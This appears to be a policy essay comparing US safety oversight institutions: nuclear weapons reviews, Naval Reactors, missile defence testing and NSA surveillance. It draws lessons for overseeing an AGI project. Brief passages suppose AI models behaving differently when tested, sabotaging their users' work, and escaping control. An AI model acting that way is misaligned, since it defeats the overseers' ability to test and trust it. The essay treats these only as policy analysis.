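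The laboratories' concerns about the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile that bombers carried while on alert, became public in the spring of 1990. The House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to investigate: Sidney Drell of Stanford, Charles Townes of Berkeley and John Foster, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. All three had long advised the government, so it was hard to dismiss them as opponents of nuclear weapons.

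Experts had given classified warnings about the SRAM-A several times since 1974. They feared that a fire during an engine-start drill, or a crash by another aircraft using the same base, might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The missile stayed on alert bombers until June 1990, when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney removed it a few weeks after the danger became public.

The panel also looked at who reviewed weapon safety. The service using the weapon always chaired the two joint groups that did this, and most of their members usually reported to that service. Drell and his colleagues called this a career conflict of interest. A newer safety committee had the same weakness. By law its chairman was a serving officer, at the time a one-star admiral, and some of the members whose programmes he had to question outranked him with two stars. The Energy Department should have been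 a counterweight, but its top warhead post had been vacant or filled by a temporary official for more than three years. The services therefore controlled most of the reviews, although the user and the reviewer were formally separate.

In 1983 the government rejected a safer explosive for the W88 warhead on the Navy's newest missile, the Trident II. The safer explosive was much less likely to go off in a fire or crash, but it held about two-thirds as much energy per pound. Using it would have meant slightly smaller yields, about 10% less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. The government judged the safety advantage minor because the Navy handled these missiles in isolated places. In 1990, new three-dimensional computer models indicated that some warheads in the stockpile carried a greater risk of an accidental nuclear explosion than earlier models had predicted.

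Drell and his colleagues recommended "red teams", experts from outside the design team who would look for dangers the designers had missed, and an advisory committee reporting directly to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy. They wanted the Energy Department to chair the joint weapons council whenever it discussed safety. In any dispute, they wrote, the builders should have to prove that a weapon was safe.

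The end of the Cold War solved much of the problem. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, published by the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group that criticises the laboratories, judged in the mid-1990s that most of the panel's concerns had gone, largely because the government had retired the weapons involved. The W88, with its more sensitive explosive, is still in service.

### Rickover's office

In 1946 the Navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover and a few colleagues to the Commission's laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn about reactors. Two years later he became head of a new nuclear power branch in the Navy's ship bureau. By 1949 he had also arranged to run naval reactor development for the Commission, so he worked for both the customer and the builder. The first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*, put to sea in January 1955.

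Rickover ran the programme for more than 33 years, until 1982. Reagan then issued an executive order preserving Rickover's arrangement, and Congress later put it into law. The director of what is now called Naval Reactors reports to the Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy and serves an eight-year term, which the two secretaries can shorten only by agreement. The present director, Admiral William Houston, is also a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads.

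Private companies make the parts, and two private shipyards build the ships. A small headquarters staff makes every major technical decision on design, purchasing, operations, maintenance and training, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025). Its engineers write the specifications, and it stations representatives at the shipyards, laboratories and main contractors to watch the work. Officers must pass its examination to become engineers on nuclear ships, and must complete its reactor course before they can command one.

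The director, Admiral William Houston, told senators in April 2026 that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, as Rickover did (*Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2026). He also led the sea trials of two new submarines in 2025.

By the end of 2024 the Navy had 97 reactors in operation and had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). An undated profile of a retiring sailor, The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*, gives a later total of more than 7,700. According to WTOP's *America 250* (2026), no reactor accident has caused a death at sea. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the whole fleet and its bases have released less than 0.002 curies of long-lived gamma radioactivity near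 shore in each of the past 55 years. That is less than the natural radioactivity in the harbour water that one submarine displaces.

Almost all these figures come from Naval Reactors. Past Environmental Protection Agency surveys of American harbours got similar results, and the White House budget office gave the programme its highest rating in a 2005 assessment, *National Nuclear Security Administration*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews new naval designs but can only give advice. Naval Reactors is also solely responsible for ordinary worker safety at its own laboratories. *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) reports no work-related deaths at Naval Reactors' Energy Department sites in 40 years.

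The programme has had lapses. In 2007 the Navy found that sailors on the submarine *Hampton* had skipped checks on the reactor's water chemistry and falsified the records. In 2014 a sailor reported cheating on examinations at the reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina. The Navy found that the cheating had gone on for years and expelled at least 34 sailors from the programme.

### The loss of the *Thresher*

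USS *Thresher* sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep-diving test about 200 miles off New England, with 129 men aboard. A Navy court of inquiry thought a pipe joint in the engine room had probably failed and that the spray had caused electrical faults that shut down the reactor. The crew tried to blow water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air lines. Some later analysts, working from underwater sound recordings, think an electrical failure came first.

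The reactor did not melt or leak significantly, so the loss of the *Thresher* does not count as a reactor accident. But on the court's account, an automatic safety shutdown stopped the reactor when the submarine most needed power to climb. Rickover's office had designed the plant and written the instructions for restarting it, and it later changed those instructions so that crews could recover power faster. Rickover blamed how the Navy designed, built and inspected ships more generally. He had a point, since the suspect joint was outside the reactor plant, but a reviewer who also designs one part of a ship will naturally look for the fault in the other parts.

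The Navy responded with a separate programme called SUBSAFE, which covers every part that keeps water out of a submarine or helps it to surface. The managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive its requirements on their own, because separate technical and safety offices must also agree. The Navy has lost one submarine since then, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not received full SUBSAFE certification. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, the investigators cited both SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors as models for NASA.

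### What two clean records are worth

Naval reactors have never had a core meltdown and warhead accidents have never caused a nuclear explosion, but the evidence behind the two records is very different. If an event has never happened in *n* independent trials, its probability per trial is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Naval reactors have run for 7,600 reactor-years without a meltdown, which puts the rate below about one in 2,500 per reactor-year. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious warhead accidents between 1950 and 1980. The absence of a nuclear explosion in those accidents shows only that the chance per accident is below about 9%, while the standard is one in a million.

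The officials who took comfort in the 1970s from the absence of an explosion were relying on very weak evidence. An AGI project would start out in the same position. A few training runs without a catastrophe would provide almost no evidence about whether the chance of one was 5% or one in a million.

### Why the reactors did better

One explanation is that the people responsible for naval reactors would suffer from an accident. Submariners sleep near the reactor, and the director goes on sea trials. Nuclear-powered ships visit more than 150 ports in over 50 countries and dependencies, and one bad leak could close many of those ports to them. A safe reactor is also more useful to the Navy, because a ship whose reactor fails loses most of its power. With warheads, the people of North Carolina bore much of the risk, while the Air Force bore any loss of range or readiness from safety measures.

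Exposure to the danger is not enough to ensure safety. Aircrews died at Goldsboro and Palomares. On 3 January 1961, three weeks before Goldsboro, a small Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators after one of them raised a control rod too far. That July, a reactor leak on the Soviet submarine K-19 fatally irradiated at least eight of its crew. The K-19 crew had every reason to want a safe reactor but no authority over its design, whereas in Rickover's programme the person who approved the reactor also went to sea with it.

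Long tenure helped too. Rickover was still in charge when early mistakes came to light, whereas the officers who reviewed warheads soon moved to other posts. But the drawbacks showed by the end of his career. In 1981 the new submarine *La Jolla* briefly lost control of its depth during a trial that Rickover, then 81, was directing, and the Navy later censured him for accepting gifts from a shipbuilder. The eight-year term was a compromise, and not every director completes it. Admiral John Richardson left after three years to lead the whole Navy. Peurifoy spent almost four decades at Sandia, but his long service did not get safety devices into warheads because he could only recommend them.

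Reporting to two departments explains less of the difference in safety than it seems to, because warheads also came under two departments. The 1985 task group found weaknesses in that joint control, under which each department could wait for the other to act. The Energy Department also managed safety poorly in its own plants, where a House panel in 1987 described problems that endangered workers and neighbours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Workers’ Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*. Rickover held authority in both of his departments, so he could appeal to one when the other resisted. He also had allies in Congress, who helped to force his promotion in 1953 after the Navy had twice passed him over. His position in both departments gave him independence, but it did not provide a second opinion on his reactors.

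The two cases differ most clearly in the power to stop work. Naval Reactors can refuse a design, reject a component or keep an officer from commanding a nuclear ship. Sandia could analyse, warn and brief, but changes needed the agreement of the service that would lose money or readiness. Drell and his colleagues proposed giving safety experts better access to the Secretaries, but others would still have made the decision.

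### What an AGI project could copy

Congress could give a technical office the power to block a training run or a new use of a model, and could require commanders to pass the office's course before their units used the model. It could also copy the director's eight-year term and the rule that two Secretaries must agree to shorten it. That rule protects a director from one hostile department, but not from a President who can dismiss both Secretaries. A director chosen for expertise in today's models might also understand much less about those in use eight years later, whereas the basic physics of a pressurised-water reactor has hardly changed since the *Nautilus*.

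It would be much harder to make the project's leaders share the danger. They could use each model on their own networks before giving it to anyone else, so that its errors or sabotage harmed them first. But that would not expose them to the harm if an agency used the model to spy on the public or attack another country. Losing control of a very capable system would endanger its builders along with everyone else, but so would nuclear war, and that danger did not stop the services from delaying refits.

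Naval Reactors was also cautious in a way that a project racing against China would struggle to copy. Its second submarine, the *Seawolf*, had a reactor cooled by liquid metal. Experience showed that pressurised water was better for ships, so Rickover settled on that design, and every American nuclear warship since has used it. The office improves one kind of reactor and learns from hundreds of examples. Those reactors do not behave differently because someone is testing them, as an AI model might. An AGI project would also probably move to a new model every few months.

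The comparison is weakest on how the technology is used. Naval Reactors both builds and reviews reactors, but it has no say in where a submarine goes or what it fires, and its idea of safety does not depend on the purpose of the voyage. A general model does the work itself, so the office judging its safety would also have to consider which orders the model should carry out.

The model's designers would face the same dilemma as the warhead designers, because commanders would want the model to carry out every lawful order and the public would want it to refuse every unlawful one. Sandia could tell a real bombing run from a crash by measuring heat, spin and electrical signals. A model has no such measurement, because a lawful order and an unlawful one may use the same words and come from the same officer.

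## Missile defence: fielding a system before testing it

In July 2004 the Pentagon lowered its first long-range interceptor missile into a silo at Fort Greely, Alaska, before anyone had fired that model at a target. Sandia's engineers had spent years trying to change warheads the services already held. For the interceptors, the President set the fielding year before the main tests took place, and the agency building the system helped define what it had to do.

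The system, called Ground-based Midcourse Defense, protects the United States from a small number of long-range missiles. A satellite detects the heat of an enemy launch, radars track the missile, and a large rocket carries a device called a kill vehicle into space. The kill vehicle uses infrared sensors to find the warhead and destroys it by colliding with it. The hardest step is telling the warhead apart from decoys, because in space a light balloon travels as fast as a heavy warhead.

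### An agency free of the usual rules

On 2 January 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld turned an existing office into the Missile Defense Agency and gave its director, Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, wider powers. Kadish (2002) told a Senate subcommittee that some of these powers "differ from traditional Departmental processes".

The commanders who will use a weapon normally start by writing down what it must do, such as how often it must hit and against which threats. Engineers build to those requirements, and testers check the result against them. Rumsfeld exempted the Missile Defense Agency from this rule. According to Government Executive's *Oversight of missile defense agency reduced* (2002), he also excused it from reporting on schedules and costs and took many of its tests away from the Pentagon's test office. Pete Aldridge, the under secretary for acquisition, said oversight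 had often meant intrusive paperwork and overlapping requests for information.

The Pentagon had a reasonable case for not setting performance requirements in advance. Nobody had built such a system before, so any performance figure written in 2002 would have been largely guesswork. The agency would instead find out what the technology could do and improve it in steps. Aldridge added that a system would return to the ordinary paperwork once the Pentagon designated it for deployment.

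The difficulty was who would judge the result. Under the Pentagon's announcement, published by the Acronym Institute, the agency was to develop the system and also to "baseline" its capability, meaning to set the official account of what it could do. Without a requirement from the users, that account was the main standard available, and the system was unlikely to fail a standard based on its own capability. The test office might have supplied another standard, but the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, complained in *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight* that the office lacked full access to the agency's test documents. Aldridge and a council of senior Pentagon officials oversaw the agency, and all of them answered to Rumsfeld.

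The exemptions outlasted him. A later Department of Defense directive still allows "nonstandard approaches to requirements generation and acquisition" for missile defence.

### The order to field

Bill Clinton had faced the same decision two years earlier. In July 1999 he signed a law that made it national policy to deploy an "effective" defence against limited missile attack "as soon as is technologically possible". An interceptor missed its target in July 2000. The next month the director of the test office made 50 recommendations for better testing, according to *Missile Defense* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. On 1 September Clinton left the decision to his successor, saying he did not have enough confidence in the technology.

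George W. Bush, who had campaigned for missile defence, withdrew from the 1972 treaty with Moscow that restricted it, effective June 2002. Shortly before that, Aldridge told reporters that test silos in Alaska could serve as an "emergency missile defense capability" once the treaty's limits ended, but stressed that nobody had decided to deploy anything, according to DVIDS, the military's news service. In August Rumsfeld proposed fielding the system in stages.

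On 11 December 2002 an intercept test failed because the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket. Five days later Bush signed the White House's *National Policy on Ballistic Missile Defense* (2002), which ordered the Pentagon to deploy a first set of defences "beginning in 2004". In it he called recent test results "impressive". He had some basis for this, since the previous four attempts had all hit. But the directive set no score the system had to reach before the Pentagon fielded it.

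To justify fielding the system, Bush wrote that North Korea and other hostile states were developing long-range missiles, that their leaders took more risks than the Soviet Union's had, and that they might use a few missiles to keep the United States out of their regions.

According to Boese's *U.S. Missile Defense Programs at a Glance*, the announced target was September 2004, two months before the presidential election. Critics suspected that the campaign had determined the schedule. The evidence is circumstantial, because Bush had promised missile defence in 2000 and had reason to want it quickly anyway. Whatever his motive, he chose the date, and the test programme had to fit it.

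### What nobody had tested

In February 2004, seven months before the September target, GAO reported that no component due for fielding had been flight-tested in its deployed form. The Missile Defense Agency had not yet used its three-stage rockets in a planned intercept. It would not demonstrate the whole system working together before September, or flight-test Cobra Dane, a radar on an Alaskan island that was critical to the defence. GAO had already urged the Pentagon to look for ways to demonstrate the radar in real conditions.

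The agency was acting on most of the test office's 50 recommendations about flight tests but would not finish many of them in time. One recommendation was to add launch sites and intercept areas, since a system tested only on similar trajectories may fail on a different one.

In April GAO added that the agency had hit its targets in half of its fiscal 2003 intercept tests, counting all its missile defence systems. Intercept tests of the ground-based interceptor had been delayed by more than ten months. GAO said nobody had tested that system in "unscripted" conditions. In a scripted test the crew knows roughly when the target will fly and what it will look like. In *Technical Realities*, the Union of Concerned Scientists called on the agency to stop deployment until it had done realistic tests.

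Deployment went ahead. On 15 December 2004 the agency tried its first intercept with the new rocket, which shut itself down in the silo. The Congressional Research Service's *Missile Defense* dates the declaration of an initial capability, with eight interceptors in Alaska and California, to the end of that month. Yet in March 2005 GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* described the Pentagon as still "on the verge of activating" the system. The system had no written requirement to meet, so its readiness depended on an announcement.

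### Hits, misses and refits

By September 2025 the agency had tried 20 times to hit a target with a ground-based interceptor and had succeeded 12 times. The count excludes a 2007 test in which the target failed.

| Period | Attempts | Hits | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2002 | 8 | 5 | Prototypes with a substitute rocket |
| 2004–2005 | 2 | 0 | Neither interceptor left its silo |
| 2006–2008 | 3 | 3 | First hits by the type already fielded |
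| 2010–2013 | 3 | 0 | Two misses with a newer kill vehicle, then one with the older |
| 2014–2023 | 4 | 4 | First hit with the newer kill vehicle; first against a target of intercontinental range |

An interceptor of the type in the silos first hit a target in September 2006, about two years after fielding began. The agency then repeated the sequence with a newer kill vehicle, which it started putting into silos in 2008, before any flight test. Both tests in 2010 missed, and the agency traced the second miss to a fault in the guidance system. It stopped taking deliveries, but it already had about ten of the new interceptors. None hit a target until June 2014.

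Repairing and retesting the newer interceptor cost more than $1 billion. Money had been a problem from the start. GAO reported in 2006 that contractors for seven missile defence programmes had overspent by about $458 million, or 14%, in fiscal 2005, mostly on the ground-based system. A SpaceNews editorial blamed the practice of producing interceptors while still testing them. The resulting refits had halted production, raised costs and reduced performance.

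The Pentagon heeded some warnings. In 2019 it cancelled a replacement kill vehicle over design problems, after spending more than $1 billion but before fielding any. The Pentagon's own engineering leadership made that decision and faced no presidential deadline for deployment.

The 12 hits in 20 tests are also limited evidence of how the system would perform in a real attack. Targets in the early tests carried a beacon that helped the system track them. In the 2008 test the target failed to release its decoys, so the hit showed little about whether the system could tell a warhead from a balloon. The system was built to stop intercontinental missiles, but it was not tested against a target of that range until May 2017. The agency first fired two interceptors at one target in March 2019, and its next intercept attempt came more than four years later, in December 2023.

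Congress still gets a yearly assessment from the test office, formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) credits the ground-based system with being able to defend the country from a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The office adds that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a particular new feature instead of reproducing combat. In fiscal 2025 the agency only simulated an intercept with the ground-based system, using a new radar's tracking of a real target. The year before, it had withdrawn money from a digital simulation of the whole missile defence network. The office believes nobody can fully assess the network's effectiveness without such a simulation.

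### Whether some defence is better than none

Bush admitted that the first interceptors were "modest". In the White House's *Statement Announcing a National Missile Defense Initiative* (2002), he argued that they would still add to American security and give the Pentagon something to improve. If North Korea launched a missile at Los Angeles, an unreliable interceptor would be better than none. A crew could also fire several interceptors at each missile.

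If each interceptor has a chance *p* of hitting and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* interceptors hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 60%, roughly the hit rate in tests, four interceptors have a 97% chance of at least one hit.

But misses are not independent when every interceptor has the same design fault, as the 2010 tests showed. If there is a 20% chance that some fault would defeat all of them, four interceptors have about a 78% chance of at least one hit, and adding more can't raise that above 80%. Realistic testing is the main way to find such faults. The problem is worse with AI, because a thousand copies of one model could check each other's work and all miss the same error.

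Bush also hoped that a defence would make hostile governments doubt the value of their missiles. To do that, an interceptor has to look as if it might work, which gives officials a reason to avoid publicising failures. The same impression could lead a President to overestimate the system and take a greater risk in a crisis. The case for early fielding is strongest when the people relying on the system know how little testing it has had.

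### What the test office can block

In operational tests, ordinary troops use equipment in conditions close to combat. Before 1983 each service ran its own tests and largely judged the results itself. Congress worried that the services were testing too little and that lawmakers were not getting the information they needed, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). In August 2026 members of both armed services committees wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that two scandals, the jamming of M16 rifles in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, had prompted the vote to create a new testing office. The Senate backed the office by 91 votes to 5, according to the letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

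Pentagon leaders had opposed the office as another layer of bureaucracy, and it had no director until 1985. That year Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York after realistic tests showed that it added little to existing weapons.

The President nominates the director and the Senate confirms them. The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, without going through the services. The services' test agencies run the trials, but on a major programme they cannot start operational testing until the director approves the plan in writing. A major programme cannot go beyond low-rate production, a limited first batch, until it has finished those tests and the director has reported on them.

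The director cannot forbid the purchase or use of a weapon. After receiving the report, the Secretary may buy a system that the director considers ineffective. If the Pentagon decides to field a weapon early, the law requires only a report as soon as practicable afterwards. The ground-based interceptors never reached the checkpoint that precedes full production, because the Pentagon treated them as research and development and Congress allowed the agency to field them with research money.

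Refusing to approve a plan can still have an effect. The office disapproved a recent version of the Missile Defense Agency's master test plan, partly because the ships that collect data during flight tests needed replacing. The agency has since received full funding for one new ship and partial funding for a second.

Access to data is a weaker point. By law, the director may see any Pentagon record he considers necessary. Yet the office reported in March 2026 that it did not have the Army's data on how Patriot, a shorter-range missile defence system, had performed in Ukraine. That data is probably the best evidence anyone has on Patriot, and the Army, which uses the system, holds it.

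### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He argued that these functions slowed weapons delivery to troops, and he expected the cuts to save $300 million a year. He also ended the office's contractor support and put Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, in charge without Senate confirmation.

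Former defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics*) that the change might speed up fielding but could deprive the Pentagon of an "honest broker". Faster fielding is a benefit, since a soldier without a counter-drone weapon is also at risk. But most of the work Hegseth cut was review, and the people running the programmes under review will seldom complain about losing it.

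The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according to GAO figures reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that, after falling to 30, the authorised number had risen to 45 by January 2026. The remaining staff had taken on too many programmes, some in fields they did not know, and for about two months they had trouble getting contractor-managed test data. They told GAO that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with unrecorded faults. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

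The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Its staff worry that the services could avoid realistic tests by using a faster purchasing route, known as the middle tier, which falls outside the office's formal mandate. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 efforts on that route.

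Congress has tried to push back by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, and by giving the office 60 days to report on the effects of the cuts. The office had not delivered that report by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By the end of July, all the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, and the lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth demanded that the reports be restored.

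Even so, the office remained willing to give unfavourable verdicts. In the year to September 2025, it judged only 4 of 11 systems (36%) fully effective in operation, compared with 53% over the previous nine years, although 11 systems are too few to show a trend. In 10 of its 28 evaluations, it could not reach at least one of its main verdicts because early fielding and early tests had produced too little data.

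Its AI work is small by comparison. The office completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on how to test whether AI systems can survive an attack, and it included AI in its cyber assessments. Quade wrote that the Pentagon's test facilities need sustained investment to cope with AI and other new technologies. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 aims to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of release.

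### Why the review arrives late

Ordinary weapons tests take much longer than 30 days. The Navy began operational tests of its *John Lewis* class of refuelling ships in October 2022, and the test office reported on them in May 2025, by which time the shipyard had delivered four ships. The report was favourable, and the Navy could still use it to decide on full production. A late report loses most of its influence if a President has already set the date for fielding the system.

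Once a system is fielded, the builder no longer has to persuade people that it works. Instead, the reviewer has to persuade them to withdraw something that commanders have put into their plans, and withdrawal looks like disarming. The test failures of 2004, 2005 and 2010 led to repairs and further tests, but the Pentagon kept the system and had 44 interceptors in place by the end of 2017. Clinton had received the test office's advice before he committed to fielding the system, so he could follow it by not going ahead.

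An AGI project would be even harder to review on this schedule. A President who believed that China was close to AGI could set a date for the first military use. The agencies waiting for the model would have little reason to object, and the builder might be the only body able to say what the model could do. Daily use would reveal some of the model's faults sooner than an interceptor's, which stay hidden until launch, but those faults would harm the people relying on its answers.

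The test office's strongest legal power also depends on a stage that AI does not have. The law pauses a major weapon between a small first batch and full production, so testers can examine it while few exist. An agency with enough chips could give a new model to all its users on the same day, so a reviewer would need the power to hold back the weights before the first user received them.

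## Warrantless surveillance after 2001: a secret system reviewed by its own users

From 2001 to 2005 the National Security Agency (NSA) ran a surveillance system that most members of Congress, most Justice Department lawyers and most judges on the responsible court did not know existed. By contrast, Congress and the newspapers heard about it when a missile interceptor missed its target.

A serving general or admiral directs the NSA, the Pentagon's agency for intercepting foreign communications. Weapons programmes usually divide building, using and testing among a contractor, a military service and a test office, but the NSA does most of this work itself. Its engineers build the collection systems, its analysts use them, and its general counsel, compliance office and inspector general check whether the analysts obey the law.

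The main outside reviewer was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Congress created it in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, after Senate investigators exposed illegal spying on Americans. The government generally needed an order from the court to wiretap inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The judges meet in secret and normally hear only the government's side.

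### An order from the Vice President's office

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney asked whether the NSA could do more. Its director, General Michael Hayden, said it could not under its existing powers, then described what would be useful and technically possible. Cheney's counsel, David Addington, drafted an order with Hayden as technical adviser. According to a leaked draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009), Hayden did not recall the NSA's own lawyers or the Justice Department taking part in the drafting. George W. Bush signed the order on 4 October.

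The President's Surveillance Program covered the content of telephone calls and internet messages, along with metadata showing who contacted whom and when. To collect content, the NSA needed probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or involved in terrorism. It could collect metadata in bulk and use it to trace a suspect's contacts, then the contacts of those contacts.

The programme was fully running within 30 days. A supplier diverted computer servers meant for other customers, which arrived at the NSA under police escort. Three telephone companies agreed to help, giving the NSA access to about 81% of international calls into and out of the United States. By January 2007 the NSA had targeted the content of roughly 37,700 telephone numbers and email addresses, 92% of them foreign.

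Bush renewed the order every 30 to 60 days for more than five years, according to a classified 2009 report, partly released in 2015, by the inspectors general of the Justice and Defense Departments, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Each renewal required a finding that the emergency continued, supported by a new assessment of the terrorist threat.

The *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), the inspectors' public version, shows that those assessments had little chance of ending the programme, though they could have been a regular test of whether it was still necessary. The first analysts did not know what their assessments were for. The CIA director's chief of staff added a paragraph, originally supplied by a White House official, that recommended renewal. If a draft did not make a compelling case, a CIA lawyer asked the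 analysts for more. Staff later called the documents "scary memos", and no director declined to sign one. The inspectors did find that the later assessments were properly prepared and that evidence of a threat from al-Qaeda was plentiful.

### One lawyer's opinion

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on what the law allows, and its lawyers normally check one another's opinions. The White House gave only one of them, John Yoo, access to this programme. His superior, Jay Bybee, learned about Yoo's part from the press. Attorney General John Ashcroft certified the first order "as to form and legality" on the day he learned of the programme. Yoo's first opinion on the programme is dated 2 November, four weeks after the surveillance began.

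Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict a President's power to order searches that protect national security. He left out a section of the act that allows 15 days of surveillance without a warrant after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He also left out the Supreme Court's 1952 decision against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, the leading case on Presidents acting against the wishes of Congress. And he misdescribed some of the surveillance he was approving.

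The NSA's general counsel, Robert Deitz, asked to see Yoo's opinion. Addington refused, but read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone line. In December 2003 the agency's inspector general and deputy general counsel asked to see it, and Addington refused them too. The inspector general found it strange that the agency had to run a legally doubtful programme "without being told the underpinning legal theory". Yet he and the lawyers maintained that not seeing the opinion had not impaired their work, because they could judge the programme's legality for themselves. The general counsel at the time had made his judgement within a day of the order, and his office never formally recorded its reasoning.

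Hayden kept even the order in his safe, and the official who approved targets for content collection was not allowed to read it. The NSA Office of the Inspector General found that this was a primary cause of two early violations. The White House did not clear an inspector general for the programme until August 2002, ten months after it began. He then found that the NSA had not reported violations to the usual overseers because none of them had the clearance to read the report. The solution was to send the reports to the President's counsel.

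### Congress and the court

By January 2007, 3,033 people had clearance for the programme, including 1,936 at the NSA, 60 in Congress and 14 at the court. Bush personally decided who outside its operations could know about it. He allowed Hayden to brief the four leaders of the intelligence committees on 25 October 2001, and about 49 briefings to members or their staff followed over five years. Only 17 took place before newspapers exposed the programme.

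Hayden recalled that nobody at these briefings suggested that the NSA should stop. But in July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Cheney by hand and kept a sealed copy of the letter. He wrote that he could not properly evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff.

The court found out partly by accident. No one had told James Baker, the Justice Department's top intelligence lawyer, about the program, although his office prepared the government's warrant applications. According to TheBlaze's *Classified report reveals how a government lawyer discovered a secret NSA surveillance* (2015), he noticed "strange, unattributed" wording in an ordinary warrant document, tracked down the source and made sure the chief judge found out. The judges needed to know because the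 government might be using information from warrantless surveillance to obtain warrants from them.

Hayden briefed the chief judge, Royce Lamberth, in January 2002 and his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, that May. Kollar-Kotelly could read a short legal memorandum but not keep it. The government never brought the programme before either judge as a case, so neither ruled on it. The other judges were not briefed until January 2006, a few weeks after the *New York Times* revealed the programme.

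### March 2004

Yoo left the Justice Department in May 2003. The White House chose Patrick Philbin to replace him as adviser on the programme, and Philbin persuaded Addington to let in Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel. Philbin and Goldsmith soon doubted Yoo's reasoning. They found a better legal argument for only part of the surveillance, based on Congress's resolution authorising force after the attacks. They objected mainly to the bulk collection of internet metadata, because Goldsmith's office found that FISA and the criminal wiretap law prohibited it.

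Ashcroft agreed with their concerns on 4 March 2004 and went into hospital the same day with severe pancreatitis. His deputy, James Comey, became Acting Attorney General. The current order was due to expire on 11 March. On 9 March Cheney warned Comey that he would put "thousands" of lives at risk if he did not recertify the programme. Comey refused to recertify it unless the White House changed it.

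The next afternoon Cheney met the Gang of Eight without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, recalled that the congressional leaders agreed the programme should continue. Three of the Democrats present later disputed this.

That evening Bush sent Gonzales and his chief of staff, Andrew Card, to the hospital with the order for Ashcroft to sign. Comey, Goldsmith and Philbin got there first. By Comey's account, Ashcroft described his legal objections in strong terms, then pointed at Comey and told the visitors that Comey was the Attorney General. Gonzales and Card left after five minutes.

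Bush renewed the programme the next morning without the Justice Department's approval. Gonzales certified the new order, which asserted that the President's powers as commander in chief overrode any contrary law, including FISA. Addington asked Hayden whether the NSA would carry it out. Hayden agreed because he knew the programme's value, his own lawyers considered it legal, and the congressional leaders had seemed supportive the day before.

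Comey, Goldsmith and FBI director Robert Mueller drafted letters of resignation. Mueller wrote by hand at 1:30 a.m. on 12 March that he would withdraw the FBI from the programme. Comey and Mueller each spoke to Bush alone that day. Comey thought that Bush had not been fully told about the department's objections, although White House staff had known of them for weeks.

Comey did not order anyone to stop cooperating. Goldsmith had advised him that the President's view of the law bound the whole executive branch, and on 16 March Gonzales wrote to Comey that Bush had settled the question. The next day Bush agreed to change the programme. Bush recalled in his memoirs that he had thought of October 1973, when the two top officials of Nixon's Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the Watergate prosecutor.

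### What the refusal changed

The officials succeeded partly because the White House valued the Attorney General's signature on the order, although no law required it. Gonzales told the inspectors general that the signature reassured the NSA and the companies, and that it would help politically if Congress or an inspector general ever investigated. Because the order expired every few weeks, the White House had to ask for the signature again on a fixed schedule. Bush also depended on Mueller, because he needed the FBI to follow up the programme's tips. AI able to do investigators' work would weaken that dependence.

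The refusal also depended on luck. Addington could have denied Goldsmith access to the programme, as the White House had denied Bybee, and fewer lawyers would then have worked on the next opinion. Ashcroft had certified the programme for more than two years. In May of that year, he wrote that he had misunderstood what some of the surveillance involved when he did so.

The result was modest. The NSA stopped collecting internet metadata in bulk on 26 March 2004. In July Kollar-Kotelly signed an order that gave the agency essentially the same authority but named the data links it could use and limited how many people could see the results. After the newspaper stories, a telephone company asked for a court order to compel its help, which led the court to approve bulk collection of telephone records in May 2006.

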